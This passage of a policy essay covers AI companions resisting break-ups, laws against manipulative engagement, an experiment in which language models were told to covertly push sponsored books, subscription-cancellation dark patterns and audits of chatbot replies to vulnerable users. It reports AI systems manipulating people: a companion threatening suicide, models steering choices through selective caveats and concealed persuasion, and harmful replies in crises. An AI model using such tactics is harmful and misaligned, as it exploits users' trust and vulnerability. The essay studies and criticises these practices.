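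One woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive and had objected to the dress she planned to wear to a party. The companion replied, "Please don't leave me... If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She told the interviewers that this scared her a lot, even though she knew it was not a real person. She said she was now afraid to try such a relationship again. Another woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, when she no longer needed its support. She said her farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether she should keep the app.

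The suicide threat shows how hard it can be to decide what a companion may say in fiction. Another user had based the character on a possessive man in a book the woman had not read. A reader who knew the book might have wanted this drama. But the woman was no longer playing a part when she tried to leave, and a suicide threat is about the strongest emotional pressure a chatbot can apply. A rule on leaving would have to apply in role-play too, or a company could avoid it by giving every companion a needy personality. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions not resist a break-up at all, and suggest that they could show users how to accept one gracefully.

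The study's sample was small, and some participants were enthusiasts who had already written publicly about their relationships. The participants also chose which chats to share. The study shows that such exchanges happen, but not how often.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a second paper that appears to draw on the same 16 people, reports that seven of them went through a break-up and five of the seven later returned. Loneliness was the usual explanation. One man went back after about a year, he guessed because he was lonely, and said he would need companions less if he had more of a social life. A woman who tried to stay away from hers compared it to taking drugs, because she had nobody to tell when she came across something fun or something good to eat.

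None of these accounts of returning depends on what the companion wrote as the person left. If they are typical, a ban on pleading would spare some people a painful scene and perhaps let a few leave sooner, but many would still come back. Sparing people that scene is reason enough for the ban, but it would do little for someone who is attached to a companion and has few people to talk to.

Other participants left without much trouble. One man lost interest in his companion when his exams ended. A woman who had started using a chatbot after a break-up with a human partner deleted the app about two months later, once she was spending more time with friends. Users like these are hard to influence as they leave, because they no longer want what the companion offers.

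Even a neutral reply can upset someone. In an example from the same paper, a woman who was angry with her companion told him, "I'm going to bed. Goodnight." He answered "Goodnight", which upset her more, evidently because she wanted him to notice that something was wrong. Under a strict rule, his reply would be correct. The rule need not require coldness, since a companion could probably acknowledge that she sounded upset and still let her go. But it would have to distinguish between showing concern and asking someone to stay.

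### Safer endings

Companies, like users, sometimes end these relationships. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, and users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized". When the Soulmate app shut down later that year, some users held digital funerals. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recounts these cases and argues that no major companion platform has designed a proper ending for these relationships.

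The researchers worked from posts in five Reddit communities about AI companions. They read a random sample of 500 and found that a tenth discussed the loss or disruption of a companion. They then used a language model to find similar posts in a collection of more than 300,000 and analysed the matches by hand. People who thought of their companion as very human tended to grieve more. Those who believed a change could be reversed often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix the companion. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure.

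That last finding supports letting users leave on their own terms, but it does not prove that choosing to leave causes the closure, because people who choose to leave may already be less attached. Leaving by choice can also hurt. The paper opens with a married father who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in its fantasy world, then wrote that he felt empty and broken.

From these patterns and from research on grief, Poonsiriwong and colleagues derive four principles for designers:

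- The ending should be explicit, so that the user isn't left wondering whether the companion still exists. In one of their mock-ups, the companion is a small cloud with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start.
- It should help the user to move on, for example by working towards personal goals, and should not encourage them to dwell on the loss.
- Role-play should have clear limits and a clear label as fiction.
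- By the end, the user should have gained social skills that they can use with other people.

The mock-ups are meant to start a discussion, and there is no evidence yet that they reduce distress. They also involve substantial influence. A companion that steers a departing user towards human friends is trying to change that person's life when they may be easy to sway. The aim is kinder than keeping a subscriber, but the user may still not have asked for this influence. A simpler ending, in which the companion says a short goodbye and the app explains what will happen to the chats, would raise fewer objections.

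What happens to the chats matters because it affects whether a user can undo the decision to leave. The woman who deleted Replika could easily undo hers. She logged in again years later and could reread her old conversations, and the companion greeted her by saying that it had missed her. Another participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* lost part of a long conversation after a technical problem and learned that it might never come back. If deleting an account permanently erases the chats, the user needs a plain warning. The warning becomes pressure when the companion adds that the user will be erasing everything they had together.

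### Laws on leaving

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of the state's bill on companion chatbots, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". Its examples include simulating "emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete their account. This is close to a legal non-influence norm, since it specifies both the moment and the kinds of influence that are off limits.

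These provisions protect only minors. They apply if the operator knows the user is under 18 or the chatbot is directed to minors, and Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the enacted law kept this limit. Under the bill, they take effect on 1 January 2027. All the participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments and in Chen and Hiniker's interviews were adults, so the rule on leaving would not have protected them.

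The example about leaving also fits some tactics better than others. "I exist solely for you" is plainly simulated distress, but "I want to say one more thing" contains no distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment. A court could still decide that the second line falls under the general ban on techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, or under a separate example about discouraging breaks. But an operator that checked its chatbot only against the example about leaving could miss this tactic, which kept people in the chat longest in the study.

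Oregon's SB 1546 also restricts manipulative engagement techniques. In *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis points out that, in protecting minors, Washington's and Oregon's laws both restrict these techniques more than California's does. A company that complies with California's law therefore can't assume that it complies with the other two.

China's rule is broader. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the Measures exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools unless they involve that kind of interaction. An earlier draft applied the duty on leaving to "emotional companionship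 services" but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted, did not define the term.

Article 19 of the final text requires providers to offer an easy way to leave. According to the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a user can ask to leave through an on-screen control, by voice or by typing a keyword. The provider must then stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction. The rule applies to adults as well as minors, and it would bar a companion from delaying the user with a sad plea, an angry reply or a promise of one more thing.

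It is less clear whether an ordinary goodbye, such as "I should probably sleep soon," counts as a request to leave in the way that typing "exit" does. The Measures also require a provider to intervene when a user is clearly in danger of suicide, but they do not specify what should happen if that user asks to leave. If a goodbye means the user intends to die, ending the conversation immediately would be the wrong response.

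The fines are modest. Where no other law sets a punishment, fines for serious violations are 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if they harm someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which would worry a large company more than a fine.

The Chinese rules have already led companies to withdraw some companions. In July 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reported that both companies would remove user-created companions from their Doubao and Qwen apps on the day the Measures took effect. The companies blamed uncertainty about the new rules as a whole, and many users were unhappy. Article 20 requires providers to tell users before they stop a service, or to publish a notice promptly if they can't, but it doesn't require them to give users a chance to say goodbye.

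## Buying and cancelling

A neutral reply to a goodbye is short and easy to write, but it is harder to be neutral with someone choosing what to buy, because a chatbot that recommends five products has to put one first and describe each somehow. Any measure of how far an AI can push a shopper therefore depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison.

### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers later had to pay them its price instead, but nobody knew that at the time. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were on average no better or worse than the rest.

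One of the five groups used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that showed a row of books to swipe through and ran on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The second group got a neutral version, in which the sponsored book came first but kept its catalogue description. The third got a persuasion version, in which the model had instructions to talk the user into choosing a sponsored book. The fourth got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. For the fifth, the persuading model also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

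| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

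The paper's main result is that AI persuasion nearly triples the rate at which people choose sponsored products, from 22.4% to 61.2%. But the first group used a search page, while the second used a chat with a model that was trying to sell, so the comparison combines the effects of chat and persuasion. The neutral chat is a fairer baseline because it had the same interface and placement as the persuasive chat, without the instruction to persuade. The rate there was 26.8%, so persuasion added 34.4 points. Moving from search to neutral chat added 4.4 points, which could be chance. The five models did not differ significantly.

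The 34-point effect is a rough estimate of pliability for this choice, and is close to the 33 points in Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios. The stakes were tiny, though. The books cost $7.40 on average, the participants were not paying, and a randomly sponsored book would suit a reader about as well as any other. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for electronics or financial products. People spending their own rent money might be harder to persuade, but a real advertiser would match products to likely buyers, which might make the persuasion stronger.

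Like the farewell studies, the experiment didn't compare different moments, since the model was trying to sell throughout the conversation. A rule that applied only at the checkout would not cover steering that began long before it.

### Labels and detection

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but the warning and the labels together lowered the rate of choosing sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, given that each group had only about 400 people, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart. Even with the labels, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as in the neutral chat.

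After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most people scored zero, because only 22.3% of the persuasion group and 14.6% of the concealed persuasion group reported any bias. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the model was promoting.

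The score of 35.1% in the labelled condition is odd, since the answer was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

When the persuasion was concealed, people chose sponsored books a third less often than when it was open, but still about 14 percentage points more often than in the neutral chat. Very few could tell they were being persuaded. A company worried about its reputation might well accept fewer sponsored choices to make its persuasion harder to notice.

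Participants could then keep their book or take $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion created genuine conviction, but that seems too strong. In every condition, more than 60% of people gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar, so many of them may have cared too little about their choice to regret it.

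The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The labelled group changed their minds as much as the others, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

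Participants who used a chatbot were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book was a good fit. A company that tracked only satisfaction would see no reason to change anything.

### How the models sold

To see which tactics the models had used, Salvi and colleagues had three other language models check each book description for six tactics that promote a book and five that disparage one. They counted a tactic only when all three agreed.

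In open persuasion, the models described nearly every sponsored book with superlatives or emotional language that the catalogue didn't justify, and almost never did so for other books. They also tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare, at 3 points. The models gave the other books caveats and warnings 55 points more often than the sponsored ones, and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

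How a model treated the rival books predicted people's choices best. When a model attached warnings to all the other books and never to the sponsored one, the user was about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated all the books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models picked their own tactics and may have replied differently to readers who already liked the sponsored book. The models used superlatives so often that the analysis could not show whether they worked.

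The result is a problem for any rule that checks one sentence at a time. Suppose a model mentions the slow pacing of four novels but not of a fifth, which is just as slow. Each warning is true and useful, but the omission steers readers toward the fifth novel, and they can't see this without knowing what the model left out. A rule against lies and flattery would allow it. The model could instead be required to treat the options alike, but whoever enforced that rule would have to compare everything the model wrote about all of them and know which product had a sponsor.

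A chatbot's tone may matter less than its instruction to sell. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bots of Persuasion*, using donations rather than purchases. They randomly assigned 360 people in the EU and the UK to one of eight chatbots, all built on GPT-4o and raising funds for an invented wildlife charity. Each chatbot was either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. After three minutes of conversation, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

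The amount people gave did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot personalities (p = 0.07). People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot gave slightly more than those who talked to an optimistic one, even though they felt noticeably worse afterwards and considered the chatbot less competent and less trustworthy. This difference was very small and at the edge of significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

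There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The chatbots' personalities did not always come across. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive, and only about a quarter did so for the optimistic, submissive versions. More importantly for the proposal, all eight chatbots asked for money, so there was no neutral chatbot to compare them with. The study shows that these styles of asking had similar effects, but it can't show how much difference the asking made. Still, the result fits with Sabour and colleagues' finding that giving a chatbot a list of manipulative tactics added nothing to the effect of giving it a hidden goal. A rule that made a sales chatbot sound calmer without changing its goal would probably not protect buyers much.

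### Rules on advertising in chats

Nobody outside a company can easily see whether its model has instructions to favour a product, so buyers depend partly on the company's promises. Salvi and colleagues point out that the industry had earlier described advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort".

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and published principles for them. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. It also said it would show no ads to users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and none near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

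OpenAI's most important promise is that ads will not influence the model's answers, and it is also the one users are least able to check. An ad in a separate box is closer to the placement conditions in the book experiment, which barely moved people's choices, than to the persuasion conditions. If the answers themselves start to favour the advertiser, labelling the ad does little.

Keeping ads out of conversations about sensitive topics is a simple non-influence norm, and it is easy to apply because a classifier only has to recognise the topic. But it misses some high-leverage moments, because these depend on the person as well as the topic. Someone who asks about depression treatments would see no ads, but someone who can't sleep after a break-up and asks for the most expensive holiday they can book tonight could see them, because the topic is travel. The norm would also miss Calo's example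 of the florist who charges more after a customer's fight with her spouse, since flowers are not a sensitive topic.

In companion apps, the pressure to buy may come from the character, as with Replika's blurred selfies. Washington's rules for minors also cover appeals to spend money to keep the relationship going. A general policy on ads may not apply to them, because there is no advertiser.

### Time to reconsider

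Cooling-off periods are an older remedy. They give buyers time to cancel a purchase but don't restrict the sales pitch. The US rule on door-to-door sales that Calo describes allows three business days. In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

A cooling-off period acts on reversibility in the leverage formula. It needs no detector, because it covers every sale of a certain kind, and it gives a hot state time to pass. These are large advantages over a rule that a model has to apply during a conversation.

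EU Directive 2023/2673 makes the right to withdraw easier to use. From 19 June 2026, a business that sells through a website or app must provide a withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. It has to be easy to find and available for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer fills in a short statement, presses a second button to confirm, and gets an acknowledgement with the date and time. A seller can't make arguing with a chatbot the only way to withdraw, and probably can't require it as a first step.

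The function is only for withdrawing from a new contract, so it doesn't help someone who wants to end a subscription after eight months. The right to withdraw also has exceptions, including one for digital content. A buyer who agrees to an immediate download and accepts that this ends the right to withdraw loses that right once the download starts. An e-book like those in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would normally fall under this exception.

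It is hard to know how often people use a cooling-off period to undo a choice that someone talked them into, because figures on returns also include items sent back for other reasons, such as shoes that don't fit. The debriefing in the book experiment offers a rough substitute. People learned exactly how the system had steered them and could choose again at no cost, yet only about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. Real buyers have to remember the deadline and do some work to cancel, and they usually never learn about the steering. But they also have longer to think and more money at stake, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a right to cancel would reverse only a small part of this kind of influence.

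Delay can even work against the buyer if silence counts as a yes. American book clubs used to send members a notice of the next selection, then ship it and charge for it unless they refused. A federal rule from 1973 gives members at least ten days to refuse. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription works the same way, giving customers plenty of time to think while the seller profits from those who forget to cancel.

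### The Amazon Prime case

People who forget, or who never meant to subscribe, eventually have to cancel. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over its Prime membership. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had enrolled people without their consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

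According to the complaint, members who found the right page and clicked "End Membership" had to go through three more pages to cancel. The first described the benefits they would lose, the second offered cheaper ways to pay, and the third had five options, of which only the last, "End Now", cancelled the membership immediately. The process took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* quotes the FTC's description of a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process and notes that signing up took one or two clicks.

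The FTC identified several kinds of dark pattern in these pages, including obstruction, misdirection and interface interference. Obstruction means adding unnecessary steps to discourage someone, such as making people "who have already expressed an intent to cancel" look at marketing and reconsider. Misdirection included using animation and a contrasting blue to draw attention away from cancelling and towards "Remind me later" and "Keep my benefits". Interface interference included placing a warning icon beside the options to end the membership, which the FTC said would provoke anxiety and fear of loss.

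Vice also cites internal documents, obtained by the news site Insider, which showed that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process. The drop is hard to interpret because it doesn't show the company why people didn't cancel. Some may have been glad to learn about a cheaper plan. Others may have given up, or closed the page believing they had cancelled.

Amazon called the FTC's claims false. It had changed its cancellation process around April 2023, shortly before the lawsuit. Before the trial, the judge found that Amazon broke the law during sign-up by taking people's billing details before disclosing all the terms. Amazon settled in September 2025, just after the trial began, so the court never ruled on whether the cancellation pages were illegal. The FTC announced a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion for an estimated 35 million people. Amazon neither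 admitted nor denied the allegations, except as the order specifically stated. *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (Axios, 2025) reports that Amazon said it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier.

The settlement, set out in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), requires a way to cancel that is not "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming" and that is available through the same medium the customer used to sign up. A customer who signed up by talking to a shopping assistant would presumably have to be able to cancel by talking to it too.

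### One offer or an obstacle course

The order also defines a "Save Offer" as any attempt to keep a customer who is trying to cancel, including a discount or just a reason to stay. The section on cancellation does not ban these offers, but people who accepted one "inadvertently" are among those who can qualify for a refund. The order therefore provides for customers who meant to leave but accepted an offer by mistake.

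There is a reasonable case for allowing an offer when someone cancels. A customer who is leaving because of the price may be happy to stay for half of it, so an honest offer can leave both sides better off. Such an offer is rational persuasion on the provider's behalf. It differs from a companion's plea to stay when the user says goodbye, which offers the user nothing.

An offer becomes an obstruction when customers have to get past it to cancel. A practical test is whether the offer would still work if the company had already processed the cancellation. For example, a chatbot could write, "Your plan ends on 3 March. If price was the problem, you can restart at half price until then." Customers who want the discount can take it, and others can close the window. If the same offer keeps far more people when it comes before the cancellation, much of its effect probably comes from the delay rather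 than the discount.

Cancelling by mistake is also usually easier to undo than failing to cancel. Someone who regrets cancelling can usually sign up again in a minute, although they may lose an old price or, if the company also deletes the account, their data. Someone who gives up halfway keeps paying every month and may not get the money back. The FTC alleged that Amazon's online process refunded no more than one monthly charge, so a person who discovered an unwanted membership after half a year could not recover the full amount that way. This is a good reason to make a chatbot lean towards carrying out the request at once when it is unsure whether the person means it.

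Even the FTC has not settled how often an honest offer helps. In its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026), a request for public comment, the agency asks whether it is unfair to make such offers "instead of promptly honoring a consumer's request to cancel". It also asks what share of people accept them, how much money those people save, and how much longer it takes to cancel after refusing one. Anyone deciding whether to allow one offer or none would need those numbers.

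### The unsettled US rule

The request for comment is part of the FTC's second attempt to make cancelling easier. In October 2024, the FTC adopted the click-to-cancel rule, which would have required companies to make subscriptions sold in any medium at least as easy to cancel as to sign up for. On 8 July 2025, days before companies had to comply in full, a federal appeals court struck the rule down on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and benefits that the law requires.

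The 1973 book-club rule is therefore back in force, but FTC staff estimated in 2024 that it covered only 25 sellers. Complaints about subscriptions and similar arrangements rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025.

The FTC's comment period on a new rule closed in April 2026. Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains that the agency may now propose a rule, propose specific amendments or do nothing further. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) describes the older laws it relies on for now. The main one, a 2010 statute on online sales that the FTC used against Amazon, requires "simple mechanisms" to stop recurring charges but doesn't describe them in detail.

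Some states have their own laws, and New York City has now adopted a rule too. *New York City Makes It Easy to Cancel Subscriptions* (Bhat, 2026) calls it the first city-level rule of its kind. From 1 October 2026, companies must make a subscription as easy to cancel as it was to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

A rule that cancelling must be as easy as signing up works well for web pages, because an inspector can count the clicks. It is harder to apply to a conversation. If signing up took one message and cancelling takes three, the company can argue that the extra two were good customer service. If signing up took a twenty-minute chat with a persuasive assistant, a twenty-minute cancellation would satisfy a literal reading of the rule.

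### When a chatbot handles the cancellation

There is very little public evidence on chatbots that handle cancellations. In its request for comment, the FTC asks how long people take to cancel online, by phone and in person, but it doesn't ask about chatbots separately. The obvious experiment would randomly assign customers who want to leave to a plain button, a chatbot that makes one offer, or a chatbot told to keep them. It would record how many cancelled, how long it took, and how many of those who stayed were glad a month later that they had. Companies could easily run this experiment and may already have done so, but they have little reason to publish the results.

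For now, the closest evidence comes from the farewell experiments and the book experiment. Neither involved customers who were determined to stop paying, and such customers may be much harder to persuade. People who are cancelling also tend to expect a sales pitch, which may make them wary.

A chatbot can do things that Amazon's pages could not. It can ask why the customer is leaving and tailor its offer to the answer, so that someone who mentions a lost job gets a different appeal from someone who mentions a rival service. It can misunderstand the request, apologise and ask for it again, and no outsider could tell from one conversation whether the misunderstanding was a fault or a tactic. But a good assistant could also help the customer by finding a forgotten subscription, explaining what they would lose and ending it in a single message, which is faster than cancelling through Amazon's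 pages.

Cancellation is at least easy to recognise. "Cancel my subscription" is a clearer signal than a goodbye, and the company already has a record of what the customer pays and when the next charge is due. Cancellation would be a sensible place to try a strict rule first, because the company can easily reverse one it processed by mistake and can check afterwards whether the charges stopped.

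## Crises, where some influence is needed

A chatbot that handles a cancellation well does what the customer asks without trying to change their mind. The same behaviour could be fatal if a user has taken an overdose and asks only for company until they fall asleep, because that user needs someone to persuade them to call an ambulance.

A person in a crisis may also be unusually easy to influence. Someone frightened and alone might do whatever a chatbot suggests, whether that is phoning their sister or paying for a premium plan. A rule for crises therefore has to treat these two suggestions differently.

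### The case for an asymmetric rule

An asymmetric rule for crises bars influence that serves the provider but permits protective influence. The rule permits some influence because no reply to a person in danger is neutral. Changing the subject, keeping the user company and suggesting a helpline each make some outcomes more likely, and those outcomes can be permanent. Since a rule can't require the model to have no effect, it has to specify which effects the model may aim for.

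Users in a crisis lose almost nothing if an AI is barred from influencing them for its provider's benefit. Buying an upgrade doesn't make anyone safer, and the company can make the same offer next week. Protective influence can have a very large benefit and usually does little harm, since a person who is given a helpline number they didn't need loses a few seconds and may be a little annoyed.

How far protective influence should go depends on how likely the danger is. Let p be the probability that the user is in real danger, B the average benefit of a protective step if they are, and c its cost if they aren't. The step is worth taking when

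p × B > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (B + c)

In the earlier example of a suicidal crisis, which used invented numbers, a message that lowers the chance of death by two percentage points has a benefit of 20,000 points. If an unnecessary helpline suggestion does 5 points of harm, about as much as losing half an hour's sleep, it is worth making whenever the chance of danger is above roughly 1 in 4,000. Sending the police to someone's home might do 2,000 points of harm if the alarm is false, so with the same benefit, it would be worth doing only if the chance of danger were above about 9%.

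The exact figures mean little, but the gap between them is a reason to allow suggestions freely and restrict stronger steps. People who expect stronger steps may also stop confiding in the chatbot, a potentially large harm that the calculation leaves out.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT users who show each of three kinds of warning sign. The newsletter Platformer applied these shares to the more than 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The last column of the table uses the same user count.

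| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together.

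All three rows count signs in messages, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But many people in danger may never mention it. The figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI gave no new ones when it described further safety changes in May 2026.

Even so, they give a sense of scale. The three groups together make up less than 0.4% of weekly users, so a strict rule for crises could leave nearly all other users unaffected. It would still affect a very large number of people, and a small error in the rule could harm thousands of them.

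### How chatbots reply to vulnerable users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta on simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan or having a belief confirmed. Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each chatbot three times, producing 810 conversations.

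Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was instructed to stay in character while trying to draw out a safety failure. Each conversation ended when it judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. Claude models then scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how concerning they were.

To check these scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the automated ones at 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors who rated the same exchange. The researchers conclude that the automated judge is at least as reliable as a single clinician, which is fair, but that is a low standard. Only ten of the doctors gave their specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist among the researchers also scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and agreed more closely with the judge.

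The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. This matters for the rule as well as the audit, because if experts often differ about whether a reply is good, a rule can't prescribe the right reply in much detail.

In the audit, replies became more concerning as conversations went on. The rise was steepest in mania and psychosis, which also had the highest average scores. Depression had a more gradual rise and average scores in the middle. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that replies that would support most people can worsen an illness. For example, agreement may strengthen a paranoid belief, and encouragement may speed up a manic plan.

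Part of the rise probably came from the simulated users, who were trying to cause failures. When the researchers rewrote the user's message just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply, the new reply was less concerning. In a second experiment, they replaced that first bad reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies scored about 0.4 points lower, and the difference lasted at least five exchanges. Changing one reply can therefore improve the rest of a conversation, but the researchers didn't try rewriting replies elsewhere, so we don't know whether this point mattered more than others.

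The chatbots' scores varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude still scored lowest when GPT-5 played the users and did the judging, though its score rose to 1.9. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. All nine models are now more than a year old, and the researchers accessed them through developer interfaces that lack some of the safety features in consumer apps. Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings and employs one of the researchers. Its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine.

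*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the Replika app itself with nine simulated users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Replika was set up as each user's boyfriend or girlfriend. A language model judged 15.2% of its 1,674 replies harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders described trying to make up for having eaten, and 56.2% when users with PTSD described using alcohol or drugs. Most of Replika's replies expressed curiosity or care and very few expressed disapproval, so a warm tone doesn't guarantee that a reply will protect the user.

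Newer tests are harder to interpret. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company didn't publish the starting rate, so the improvement could have been from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes more than 4,000 prompts sent before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters, the chatbot also did not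 consistently suggest a crisis line or professional help.

OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent and child link accounts, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that alerts arrived only for those with weeks of sensitive conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links accounts because of an immediate worry may get no alert that night.

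### Three cases

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that they plan to end their life and then says goodbye. Under the asymmetric rule, the companion may ask them to stay, although the same request would be unwelcome on an ordinary evening. It may also urge them to call a crisis line or wake a flatmate. It must not use the moment to deepen their attachment, and if the free messages run out, the app should continue the conversation without asking for payment.

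When a companion asks a user to stay, the request also benefits the company that runs the app, so a reasonable test is whether it leads the user to someone who can help. "Stay with me while you call your brother" does this, while "Stay with me, I'm the only one who understands you" keeps the user in the app and away from other people. Once the brother has arrived, the user's safety no longer gives the companion a reason to keep them in the conversation. The rule works well in this case because the danger is great and the user can ignore the suggestion if the companion has misunderstood.

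Suppose a woman who has had depression for 20 years tells a chatbot that it has been another grey week. She has a doctor and a treatment plan, and there is no sign of immediate danger. Giving her a helpline number would help little the first time and not at all by the tenth, and she may reasonably take it as a refusal to listen. Protective influence has almost no benefit here, so even a small harm outweighs it. The chatbot should mostly talk with her about the week.

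The ban on influence that serves the provider still helps her. Her illness is what Xu and colleagues would call a vulnerability situation, and a sales pitch built around her loneliness would be no better on a quiet day than in an emergency. But the rule doesn't cover how the chatbot can be good company. The results from Replika suggest that the chatbot also shouldn't simply agree with whatever she says about herself, and the rule gives little guidance on that.

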